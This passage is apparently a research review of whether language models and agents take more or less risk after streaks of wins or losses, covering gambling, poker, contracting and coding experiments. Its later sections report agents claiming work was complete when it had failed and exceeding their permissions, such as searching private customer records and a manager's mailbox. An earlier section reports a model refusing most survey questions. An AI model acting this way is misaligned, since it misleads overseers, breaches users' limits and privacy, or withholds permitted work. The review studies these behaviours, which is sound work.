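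In their simulations, the effect could sustain itself. They gave a learner the same reward of 10 five hundred times. With f = 1, its estimate settled at 10. With f = 1.2, good mood pushed the estimate too high, the next rewards disappointed, and the resulting bad mood pushed it too low, in a cycle that never died out. An agent that learned this way might swing between boldness and timidity even when its results had stopped changing.

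Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, tested risk-taking more directly by including options with the same average value but different spreads. People chose the riskier option more often after good surprises and less often after bad ones. This seems to contradict Schneider and colleagues, whose participants grew more cautious when good gambles surrounded the test choices. Perhaps those participants had come to expect gains, so an ordinary pair of gambles disappointed them. If so, risk-taking depends on whether results beat expectations, and a long winning run would lose its effect as the learner got used to it.

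### Learning with fixed weights

In standard reinforcement learning, each reward changes numbers that the program stores, such as a table of Q values or the weights of a neural network. While an AI agent is working, normally only its context changes. Researchers can still fit a learning rate to the agent's choices, but this only describes its behaviour, and the model need not contain anything like Q values. Deleting the record of past rewards from the context removes whatever the agent learned from it, while a change in the weights would remain.

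Training can also produce a network that learns within its context. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to play slot machines with randomly drawn chances of winning (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). They then froze the weights and let the networks play new machines. The networks learned more from good surprises than from bad ones, which probably helped them win, since the training rewarded only total winnings. The experiment did not measure whether the networks took more risk after a streak.

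Unequal rates can help because they sometimes make the better machine stand out more. *Three heads are better than two* attributes this idea to Cazé and van der Meer. If a machine pays +1 with chance p and −1 otherwise, the two-rate formula becomes

Q = (pg − (1 − p)b) / (pg + (1 − p)b).

The table uses this formula for two pairs of machines, with chances of winning taken from some of Schubert and colleagues' tasks. A bigger gap between the two machines' chances makes the better one easier to pick.

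| Chances of winning | Gap with equal rates | Gap with g = 0.2, b = 0.1 | Gap with g = 0.1, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Optimistic learning rates help where wins are rare and hurt where they are common. If training tunes an agent's learning rule to one kind of task, the agent could be too bold or too timid in another.

### Language models at the slot machines

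Schubert and colleagues also tested an early language model, Claude v1.3. It made 96 visits to four imaginary casinos, each with two machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed all its earlier results. Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 for those that were worse. If these rates are accurate, the model would value a machine that pays 50 cents half the time at about 45 cents, instead of its true average of 25. People in a matching experiment had the same bias, but a weaker one.

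In another version, the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid. The bias reversed for that machine, so the model learned most from results that supported its choice. In a third version, some entries in the record read "someone else played" instead of "you played". The model gave good and bad surprises equal weight in those entries, but on its own plays the rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. The rates therefore depend on the task and on how the record describes the results. An agent that takes over another agent's log might weigh good and bad results more evenly if the log makes clear whose results they were.

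A simpler possible explanation is that the model tended to repeat its choices. A player who sticks with a machine out of habit will seem to ignore its losses. *Three heads are better than two* adds a term for repetition for this reason, and *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* tries to separate habit from uneven learning in people. The two basic models that Schubert and colleagues compared had no repetition term. Habit could also explain why the bias reversed for the machine not chosen and disappeared when someone else made the choices.

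*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on several tasks, including a similar slot-machine task. Of the seven models it shows in detail, almost all had a strongly optimistic learning rate, meaning that they learned much more from good surprises than from bad ones. Such optimism in one task evidently doesn't guarantee boldness in another. In a balloon task, where each pump earns more but may burst the balloon and lose everything, the same models either never took any risk or always risked everything. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version, which had further training for conversation, were at opposite extremes.

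### The latest result

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash make the same choice for 100 rounds, showing them the payoffs of both options after each round. In one task, the safe option gave nothing, while the risky option gave +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. The models chose the risky option 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how past results were formatted, compared with 71% for people. Another task reversed the signs, so the risky option gained 0.1 on average, but the models chose it 14% to 49% of the time, compared with 28% for people.

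The models' choices mostly followed the latest result, even though they look reckless in one task and timid in the other. Averaged over four tasks, between 78% and 91% of their choices matched a rule of picking whichever option had just given the better result, compared with 67% of people's choices. Right after a loss of 10, the models rarely chose the risky option, but by the following round they had mostly gone back to it. When GPT-4o mini's only record was the running chat, its choices fit another short-memory rule even better, which was to repeat a choice after a gain and otherwise switch.

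An agent that picks whichever option just gave the larger reward is in effect using a learning rate of 1, so its estimate is always the latest reward. Five losses in a row then have the same effect as one. The agent reacts strongly to each result but shows no lasting drift, because the next result replaces the estimate.

This is hard to reconcile with Schubert and colleagues' finding that models learn slowly from bad results. The two studies used different models and different losses. A bad result for Claude v1.3 meant missing out on 50 cents, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models could lose ten times what they usually won.

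Listing the whole history in every prompt only slightly reduced the models' focus on the latest result, although they could have used the list to calculate each option's average. Newer models may well do so, given how often they now calculate expected values when given the odds. They would then react less to a single loss, but they would still be subject to the hot-stove effect, because the list can't include results from options they never tried.

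## Do language models bet more after wins or after losses?

It is still unclear whether language models bet more after wins or after losses. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a slot machine and measured how their bets changed after each result. By their measure, the models raised their stakes after losses and, to a lesser extent, after wins, but a player that ignored its results could produce almost the same figures. The other experiments on betting are smaller or change a model's balance without any winning or losing.

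### How models treat risk before any streak

Most current models start close to risk neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models the 20-token gamble in a benchmark that the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in November 2026. When the models played for themselves and the tokens had no stated use, all nine switched to the sure amount somewhere between 9.1 and 10.4 tokens. A risk-neutral player would switch at 9.5.

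They also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In six of the families, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often. The older models could mostly work out the expected value too, but they more often chose against it because of details in the story. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, its explanation ignored the story altogether 35% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. This is only suggestive, because a model's written explanation may not show how it reached its choice.

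Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the newest models. It was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it chose a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. It noted that the gamble averaged 45, but argued that its independence was the wrong thing to maximise. This seems to reflect how it valued the outcomes more than a general dislike of uncertainty.

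Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four models the team tested most closely for stability. The paper's text describes it as substantially more stable than the others, but the table reports spreads, so higher numbers mean less stability. Rewording the question without changing its content moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to 0.86 tokens, even after the team excluded the most extreme fifth of the results. The same rewordings did not move GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 at all.

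Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every question about tokens for itself, and up to a third of the questions in some versions of a gamble with no story. The researchers describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer isn't the same as choosing the safe option. In the scenario about independent decisions, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording. We therefore don't know how much risk Opus 5.5 would take.

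A model's attitude to risk seems to carry over, at least roughly, between different kinds of task. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through hidden winds, sorting patients by urgency, and dividing money between investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions, which the researchers sorted into five levels from cautious to aggressive. They then compared how aggressively participants acted at the same danger rating, which is close to holding beliefs about the odds fixed, as the definition of risk appetite requires.

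Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three jobs. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models covered a narrower range than the people did, though six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups varied equally. Participants gave the drone ratings after seeing how the flight went, so a crash might have made the same wind seem more dangerous. This would be outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

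Neither study tested the effect of a streak. Mikaelson and colleagues asked every question separately, with no record of earlier results, and Sun and colleagues reset the models' memory between the repeated trials they used to check consistency. The results still give some reason to expect streaks to have little effect when the odds are stated, since a model that only calculates expected value will get the same answer after five losses as after five wins. Streaks could have more effect where the model has to rely on judgement, as Opus 5 often did.

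### An unfavourable slot machine

In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, each model started with $100 and could bet or stop in every round. Each bet paid three times the stake 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1). A player who knows this and wants to make money should stop immediately, regardless of earlier wins or losses.

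Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed $10 bet and 1,600 in which it chose its bet, from $5 to $100. The prompt showed the balance and the recent results. It could also include any combination of five additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average chosen bet |
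|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

Much of the large difference between the two kinds of game has nothing to do with streaks. A player with $100 has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go broke, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. When the models chose their bets, some of the bankruptcies also happened before the model had any result to react to. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost everything on its first bet in 320 of the 769 games in which it went broke.

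Lee and colleagues dealt with part of this by matching the maximum bet. They set limits of $10, $30, $50 and $70 for three of the models. In one version the model had to bet exactly the limit, and in the other it could bet anything up to the limit. With all five additions in the prompt, choosing the bet led to more bankruptcies in all 12 comparisons, though in two of them the difference could be chance. At the $70 limit, Gemini played every game in both versions. It went broke 20% of the time with fixed bets averaging $64.50 and 62% of the time with chosen bets averaging $47.90. (The fixed bets averaged less than $70 because a player with less than that staked whatever it had left.)

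The models that went broke more often placed smaller bets. They played for longer, which is enough to ruin a player in an unfavourable game. Gemini averaged 5.9 rounds when it chose its bets and 2.9 when it didn't.

A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B separated the freedoms that come with choosing a bet:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after the first loss | Average rounds |
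|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters set the bet at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model names one bet for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model chooses again each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting the models choose their bet once made little difference. Letting them choose again each round raised the bankruptcy rate from 5% to 85%, although the average bet fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models went broke by betting again after a loss, not by betting large amounts. This is plausibly because a player who can switch to a small bet can always afford another round, whereas a player who has just lost $70 of its $100 must risk everything it has left.

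This matters for an agent that manages money, whatever the cause. An owner who lets an agent revise its position every hour may get very different results from an owner who approves a single plan, even with the same spending limit. But to show that losses cause the models to bet again, we would have to compare how often they do so after losses and after wins. In the first version of the paper, the four commercial models carried on 81% to 89% of the time after winning streaks and 76% to 80% of the time after losing streaks. If anything, losing made them slightly more likely to stop.

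The bankruptcy rate also depended heavily on the prompt. Across four of the models, when the models chose their bets, the rate rose from 11.5% with none of the five prompt additions to 59% with all of them. Only a quarter of the games had prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning, so in most games a model could reasonably treat its results as evidence about the machine. Among prompts with three additions, 28% of games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt gave both facts and 36% when it left out at least one.

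It helped more to tell the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. In a test with a $70 limit where the models chose their bets, this cut bankruptcies from 82% to 47% for LLaMA and from 32% to 2% for Gemini. LLaMA's remaining 47% is hard to explain as learning about the odds, because the prompt already included the average loss and the best choice.

### Targets that move

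When a model has a goal, a past result can give it a reason to take risks. Lee and colleagues tested this with an investment game in which the safe option returned the stake and ended the game. In the runs with the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma, the three risky options offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lost 10% of the stake on average, so they differed only in the spread of outcomes.

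When the prompt told the models to set their own target, the bankruptcy rate rose by 17 percentage points on average. The rise was 24.5 points for the four commercial models. For the two open models together it was 2 points, which could be chance.

By a strict count, the commercial models also raised their target during play in about a third of the games in which they had been told to set one, and in almost none of the others. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for $500 to have a buffer for later rounds. This resembles the house-money effect that Thaler and Johnson found in people. In another game, Claude 3.5 Haiku was down to $66 and reasoned that it needed another $34 to get back to $100, which resembles the break-even effect they also found.

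However, a model that takes more risk because it is short of a target may be following its instructions well. Suppose a player at the slot machine has $50 and cares only about reaching $150. Staking everything at once gives a 30% chance. Betting $10 at a time gives less than 20%, because the player has to make more bets and the odds on each one favor the machine. Big bets are the right choice for that player, but an observer who didn't know about the target would think they were reckless. The moving targets are more worrying, since a player who keeps raising its target after winning never has a reason to stop.

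### Testing the measure

The stake-share figures seem to answer the question more directly. In the later version of their paper, for NeurIPS 2026, Lee and colleagues report that when models chose their bets, the stake share rose by an average of 58% after one loss and by 28% after one win. When the bet was fixed, it rose by 10% after one loss. These are relative changes, so a share that goes from 10% to 15% has risen by 50%.

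The 10% rise with fixed bets should make us suspicious, because those models could not change their bets. A player who bets $10 out of $100 and loses has $90 left, so another $10 is 11.1% of the balance. The share has risen by 11% with no change in behaviour. More generally, if a player stakes a fraction f of its balance, loses, and bets the same amount again, its stake share rises by

f / (1 − f).

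When a model loses a bet and repeats it, the same bet is a larger share of its remaining money. The relative rise in that share grows quickly with the size of the bet, from 25% for a $20 bet from $100 to 82% for a $45 bet. If each model in the experiment had bet its average amount from $100, lost, and repeated the bet, the rise would have been 12% for GPT-4.1-mini, 81% for Gemini, and between 21% and 31% for the other four. The games with $10 bets therefore remove only part of this effect from the comparison.

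The other problem is that the measure counts every fall in stake share as zero. Suppose a model's share is 10%, and in the next round it is equally likely to be 15% or 5%. The average share is still 10%, but the measure records a 50% rise half the time and zero the other half, for an average rise of 25%. Any model whose bets vary will therefore appear to be raising them. The fixed bets can't correct for this either, since they don't vary.

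The two problems together can produce the whole pattern. Imagine a player that flips a coin before each round to decide whether to bet $10 or $25, and pays no attention to whether it has been winning. The table shows what the measure would record for its second bet, after a first bet from a balance of $100:

| First bet | Second bet | Recorded rise if the first bet lost | Recorded rise if the first bet won |
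|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 11% | 0 |
| $10 | $25 | 178% | 108% |
| $25 | $10 | 0 | 0 |
| $25 | $25 | 33% | 0 |
| Average | | 56% | 27% |

The averages almost exactly match what Lee and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since a player that chose between $15 and $30 would score 49% and 13%. The models surely didn't bet by flipping coins, but any player that does will score higher after losses than after wins, because a loss shrinks the balance and a win enlarges it.

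The evidence for the claim about wins is weaker, because the 28% figure is barely above the 25% that ordinary variation produced in the simple example above. Models did sometimes raise their bets sharply after a win, since the balance had grown and the bet had to grow faster for its share of the balance to rise. But the figure doesn't show that they did this more often than they cut their bets. The evidence for the claim about losses is stronger, since 58% is well above what most of these models would score by repeating their average bet, although variation could account for the difference.

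The first version of the paper measured the same behaviour in dollars and reached the opposite conclusion. For the four commercial models, the rate of bet increases rose from 14.5% after one win to 22% after five in a row, while after losing streaks it stayed between 7% and 10%. Lee and colleagues concluded at the time that chasing wins was the dominant pattern. But measuring in dollars has the reverse bias, because a model that always bets the same share of its balance will bet more dollars after every win and fewer after every loss. The figure for five wins must also rest on few cases, because at a 30% chance of winning, only about one in 400 sets of five rounds is all wins. The rates are also averages, and only some of the four models raised their bets after winning.

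A better comparison would be between bets made just after a win and bets made just after a loss, with the same balance and in the same round. Lee and colleagues do compare each bet with the usual bet at that balance and round when they study the models' internal activity.

They also searched the models' explanations for phrases about recovering losses. In five of the six models, these phrases were more common when the model chose its bets. But the search counts them whether the model endorses the idea or rejects it. In one of the paper's examples of loss recovery, GPT-4.1-mini wrote after three losses that it might be tempting to bet more to recover faster, but warned that this could use up its money.

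All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models that calculate the expected value would presumably stop at once if they knew the odds, leaving no streak to study. Even the two GPT models in this experiment never went broke in the matched-limit test when the prompt had none of the additions. So the results are evidence of what can happen when a weak model gets an encouraging prompt, but they are little evidence of how often current agents behave this way.

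### A rich, a poor and a middle-income gambler

A study that tested only GPT-4.1 found that it bet more after wins than after losses when it played a middle-income person. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) told the model to play a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. It then played slot machines that paid double the stake, for up to 50 rounds, without knowing the odds. In the middle-income role, it bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after losses. In the poor role, its bets stayed about the same. In the rich role, it nearly always quit after one round, so there were no streaks to compare.

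Changes in the balance could explain the difference between $30 and $25 just as well as the hot-hand belief Dubedy sees in it. A player who starts with $500 and wins two $25 bets has $550, and one who loses two has $450. Since $30 is 5.5% of $550 and $25 is 5.6% of $450, on these figures the model was betting about the same share of its money in both cases. The real balances would have varied, but sessions in this role lasted only about eight rounds on average, so most balances were probably not far from $500.

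Learning could explain some of the difference too. The model didn't know whether the machine paid well, and two wins are weak evidence that it did. Dubedy doesn't report a statistical test of the streak effect, which appeared in only one of the two roles where it was possible.

The role had a far bigger effect than any streak. In the poor role, the model played 37 rounds on average and bet about 13.5% of its starting balance each time, compared with 4.5% in the middle-income role. But the roles differed in their instructions as well as in their amounts of money. The rich player was instructed to preserve wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks, so the differences in behavior don't show how becoming poorer would affect a model.

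### Fewer chips at the poker table

The poker experiments in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* come closer to isolating the effect of a smaller balance. They used six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every player normally started with 1,000 chips, but in some games the researchers gave one player only 500 or 100 and left everything else the same. They counted how often that player chose to put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised the bet at that stage.

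Most of the models became more cautious with fewer chips. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the largest drop in hands entered, and Claude and DeepSeek also entered clearly fewer. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips. Gemini hardly changed. We would expect a loss chaser to try to gamble its way back, but none of the six models did.

But the researchers assigned the small stacks, so the models hadn't lost anything. They also showed the models only the current state of the game, with no record of earlier hands. And because a small stack changes which hands are worth playing, some of the caution may have been good strategy.

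When the researchers in the same study seated six different models together, GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands and played more boldly than it had against copies of itself, while Gemini won 8% and played more cautiously than before. The change of opponents is a more likely cause of these shifts than winning or losing, because neither model could see its record except as far as the stack sizes revealed it. GPT-5.4 also probably won more hands partly because it played more of them.

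## Does a record of success or failure change how an agent does ordinary work?

A record of failures makes some agents turn down more work and some models worse at the work they accept. Nobody seems to have tested whether a record of successes makes an agent careless, although carelessness is probably the bigger worry for anyone who leaves an agent running for months.

Most agents write code, order parts or answer customers rather than place bets. They take a risk when they accept a job they may fail at, skip a check, or do something nobody asked for.

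A good record can justify some reduction in checking. Suppose a check costs $1 and an undetected mistake costs $50. A risk-neutral agent should check whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. If it started with no idea how reliable it was, its estimate of that chance after n clean runs is 1 / (n + 2), so it should keep checking until it has had about 48 clean runs. If it stops after five, it has become either bolder or too sure of itself.

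An agent that stops checking its work also stops finding its mistakes, so its record will look clean unless someone else catches them. This is the hot-stove effect in reverse, because the agent never discovers that it was too optimistic.

### Nine contracts in a row

The most direct evidence on whether past results change an agent's willingness to accept work comes from Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine small programming jobs, one after another. A job paid $1 if the code passed all its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the job. If it accepted, it wrote the code and immediately learned whether the code had passed. Earlier jobs, decisions and results stayed in its context.

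The jobs came from two pools, one that the models could solve and one that they couldn't. Each model went through all 2^9 = 512 possible sequences of nine jobs from the two pools, so the next job always had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. A model that accepted every job or declined every job would break even on average. A model that accepted only the jobs it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per job.

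Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective, and by the fifth job it accepted about half of what it was offered, as a perfect judge would. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed close to zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned far more on the ninth job than on the first. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so a more capable model didn't always learn more.

The models that improved did so mainly by declining more jobs, since they got only slightly better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. Declining more jobs can be enough to raise earnings. Suppose a model earns $1 for each job it solves and loses $1 for each it fails. It accepts 100 jobs, of which 50 are solvable, and breaks even. It then drops the 50 jobs it thought it was least likely to solve, and 30 of those are unsolvable. That leaves 30 jobs it can solve and 20 it can't, so it now earns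 $10.

### Lower confidence or less appetite?

A model that declines more and more jobs looks as if it is growing timid. Because the models stated their chances of success, Barkan and colleagues could check whether their beliefs had changed instead. For each balance w that a model might hold, they looked for the cut-off c(w) in stated confidence that best separated the jobs it accepted from those it declined. At the cut-off the model should be indifferent between the two, so

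c(w) u(w + 1) + (1 − c(w)) u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value it places on a balance. A risk-neutral model would have a cut-off of 50%. The fitted cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions, and every model was risk averse at every balance.

A high cut-off explains how a small loss of confidence could lead a model to decline many more jobs. Suppose the cut-off is an 80% chance of success and the model gives most jobs 85%. If a few failures lower that estimate to 75%, the model will decline most jobs, even though its appetite for risk has not changed. On this reading, the models' beliefs about their chances changed, and their decisions were approximately rational given those beliefs.

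The models' estimates of their chance of success also moved in the right direction. But half the jobs were impossible for them, and even on the ninth job their average estimate was above 50%. They had learned too little from their failures rather than overreacting to them.

There are some reasons to doubt that appetite stayed constant. The prompt instructed models to decline any job they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, but it gave no matching advice about successes. The high cut-offs and growing selectivity may therefore partly reflect these instructions. Also, if a model accepts nearly everything, a low cut-off will predict nearly all its decisions even if the model isn't using one.

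The cut-offs may also have drifted, since most models were less risk averse when they were more than $2 down. Every model started at zero, so its balance was its successes minus its failures, and we can't tell whether it was reacting to the debt or to the failures. Either way, this change made them bolder after losses, as in the break-even effect, while their fall in confidence made them more cautious. The number of accepted jobs shows only the combined effect.

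Barkan and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, because a model that could reason privately might have solved the job before stating its chance of success. The results may therefore not apply to agents that reason before accepting a job.

### Confidence during a long job

An agent on a long job can see its own progress well before anyone tells it whether it has succeeded. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 real software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked them after every call how likely they were to succeed. Four of the models could reason first. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

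An agent with accurate beliefs can reasonably gain some confidence on a job that is going well, but it should lose confidence on others, so that its average over many jobs stays equal to its true success rate. The Sonnet models' average confidence started above their true success rate and rose further. It rose quickly on the jobs they eventually completed, but it also rose, more slowly, on the ones they failed.

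Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend with newer models and 100 harder repairs. They had a second copy of the same model judge the work. Some copies read the log of a job in progress, while others saw only the finished code and the task:

| Model | True success rate | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | From the finished code |
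|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The judges' confidence fell as the log grew, but it fell about equally on jobs that succeeded and jobs that failed, so the longer log did little to help them predict the outcome. By the three-quarter mark, Opus 4.5 had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

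The two studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an outsider and told it to look for signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. That would fit both results, but the models and tasks also differed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Both studies found changes in stated beliefs about the odds, but neither measured what an agent would risk at given odds.

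### Records that flatter the agent

Agents often write their own records, and these tend to be too favourable. *CURA* (2026), which proposes an alarm system for agents that operate computers, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one solved 290, claimed to have completed 331, and never reported a failure. The weaker one solved 113, claimed 214, and reported failure 142 times. If each agent's claims became its record, the stronger one's success rate would appear to be 92% instead of 80%, and the weaker one's 59% instead of 31%.

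Agents' claims that they completed a task are often wrong because they stopped checking too soon. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation, and finished without looking at the order. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every altered task complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but more than half of those had failed too.

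Coding agents make similar mistakes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, but it pushed its code to the wrong branch and reported that the work was done.

None of this work varied the agent's earlier record, so it can't show whether success makes agents check less. But it does show how an agent could get a long winning streak it didn't earn. Even an agent that responded rationally to such a record would take too much risk.

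### When failures cause more failures

A bad record can also make an agent worse at its job, which an observer could easily mistake for recklessness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that involves no risk. The model has a list of words, each with a number. On every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model properly adds the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

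Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. With no errors in the record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. They call this self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. They argue that training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

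Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were as accurate on the hundredth turn when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right, and they didn't refer back to those answers in their written reasoning. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

Whether a thinking model can ignore its earlier answers may depend on the task. It can do so in addition because each sum is a small new problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles with failed reasoning attempts in their context. The models got worse and tended to repeat the structure of the failed reasoning, even when the attempts were labelled as wrong. The most advanced models also got worse, but by less.

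The best-controlled evidence on agents that take actions comes from *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model completed 40% of tasks when its record held no failed actions, and 7% when failures took up at least two fifths of the record's text. Hard tasks cause more failed actions and are also less likely to be completed, so this gap alone is weak evidence that a record of failure makes an agent perform worse.

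Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs partway through and inserted one, two or three failed actions with their error messages. The actions left the simulated house unchanged, and the agent kept the same number of remaining moves. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in the success rate, in percentage points, compared with an untouched record:

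| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failure records lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three turns inserted, the extra length alone accounted for about two thirds of the drop in success. Three repeats of the 25% tests gave nearly the same figures. The effect is real in this setting, but the evidence comes from one small model in one simulation, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether inserting successful actions would help. Deleting failures from the record raised success, so editing the record is a possible remedy.

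The agent in this experiment couldn't decline the task or choose a safer one, so a lower success rate isn't evidence about its appetite for risk. But the result affects how we should judge agents that have a choice. If failures in the context lower an agent's chance of success, an agent that turns down more work after failing is responding to a real change in its odds, and some of what looks like timidity is good judgement. An agent that keeps accepting the same jobs after a run of failures would then be taking a bigger risk than before, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

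### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also take risks by exceeding its permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks that each have a permitted way to finish and a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable models of the 13 tested exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs. This was usually avoidable, since in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by some model succeeded without doing so.

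Cao and colleagues count any unauthorized action as authorization drift, even one on the first step. Their evidence on whether agents overstep more as a run goes on is mixed. Collecting too much data, the most common violation, peaked between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. Going beyond the requested objective, or carrying on past the intended end, was most common between 60% and 80%. Use of forbidden tools peaked after 70%.

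These later peaks are weak evidence that agents grow bolder. An agent can hardly continue past the end of a job until it has nearly finished it. The tasks also place the temptations in the results of permitted steps, so the agent encounters them only after doing some permitted work. The length of the run alone could also matter, for example if the original instructions have less influence once they are thousands of words back. Cao and colleagues didn't vary whether the earlier steps had gone well or badly, so their results can't separate the effect of success from the effect of being late in the run.

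### The missing experiment

To find out whether success makes agents careless, a researcher would need to give two copies of the same agent histories of equal length, one showing only successes and the other a mix of successes and failures. The researcher would then count how often each copy runs its tests, stays within the request, and asks before doing something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

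Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about the effect of an agent's history needs a test of this kind, and they collect many experiments that alter a record. None of these experiments covers the central case, which pairs a success-only record with any of these measures, and no such experiment seems to have appeared elsewhere.

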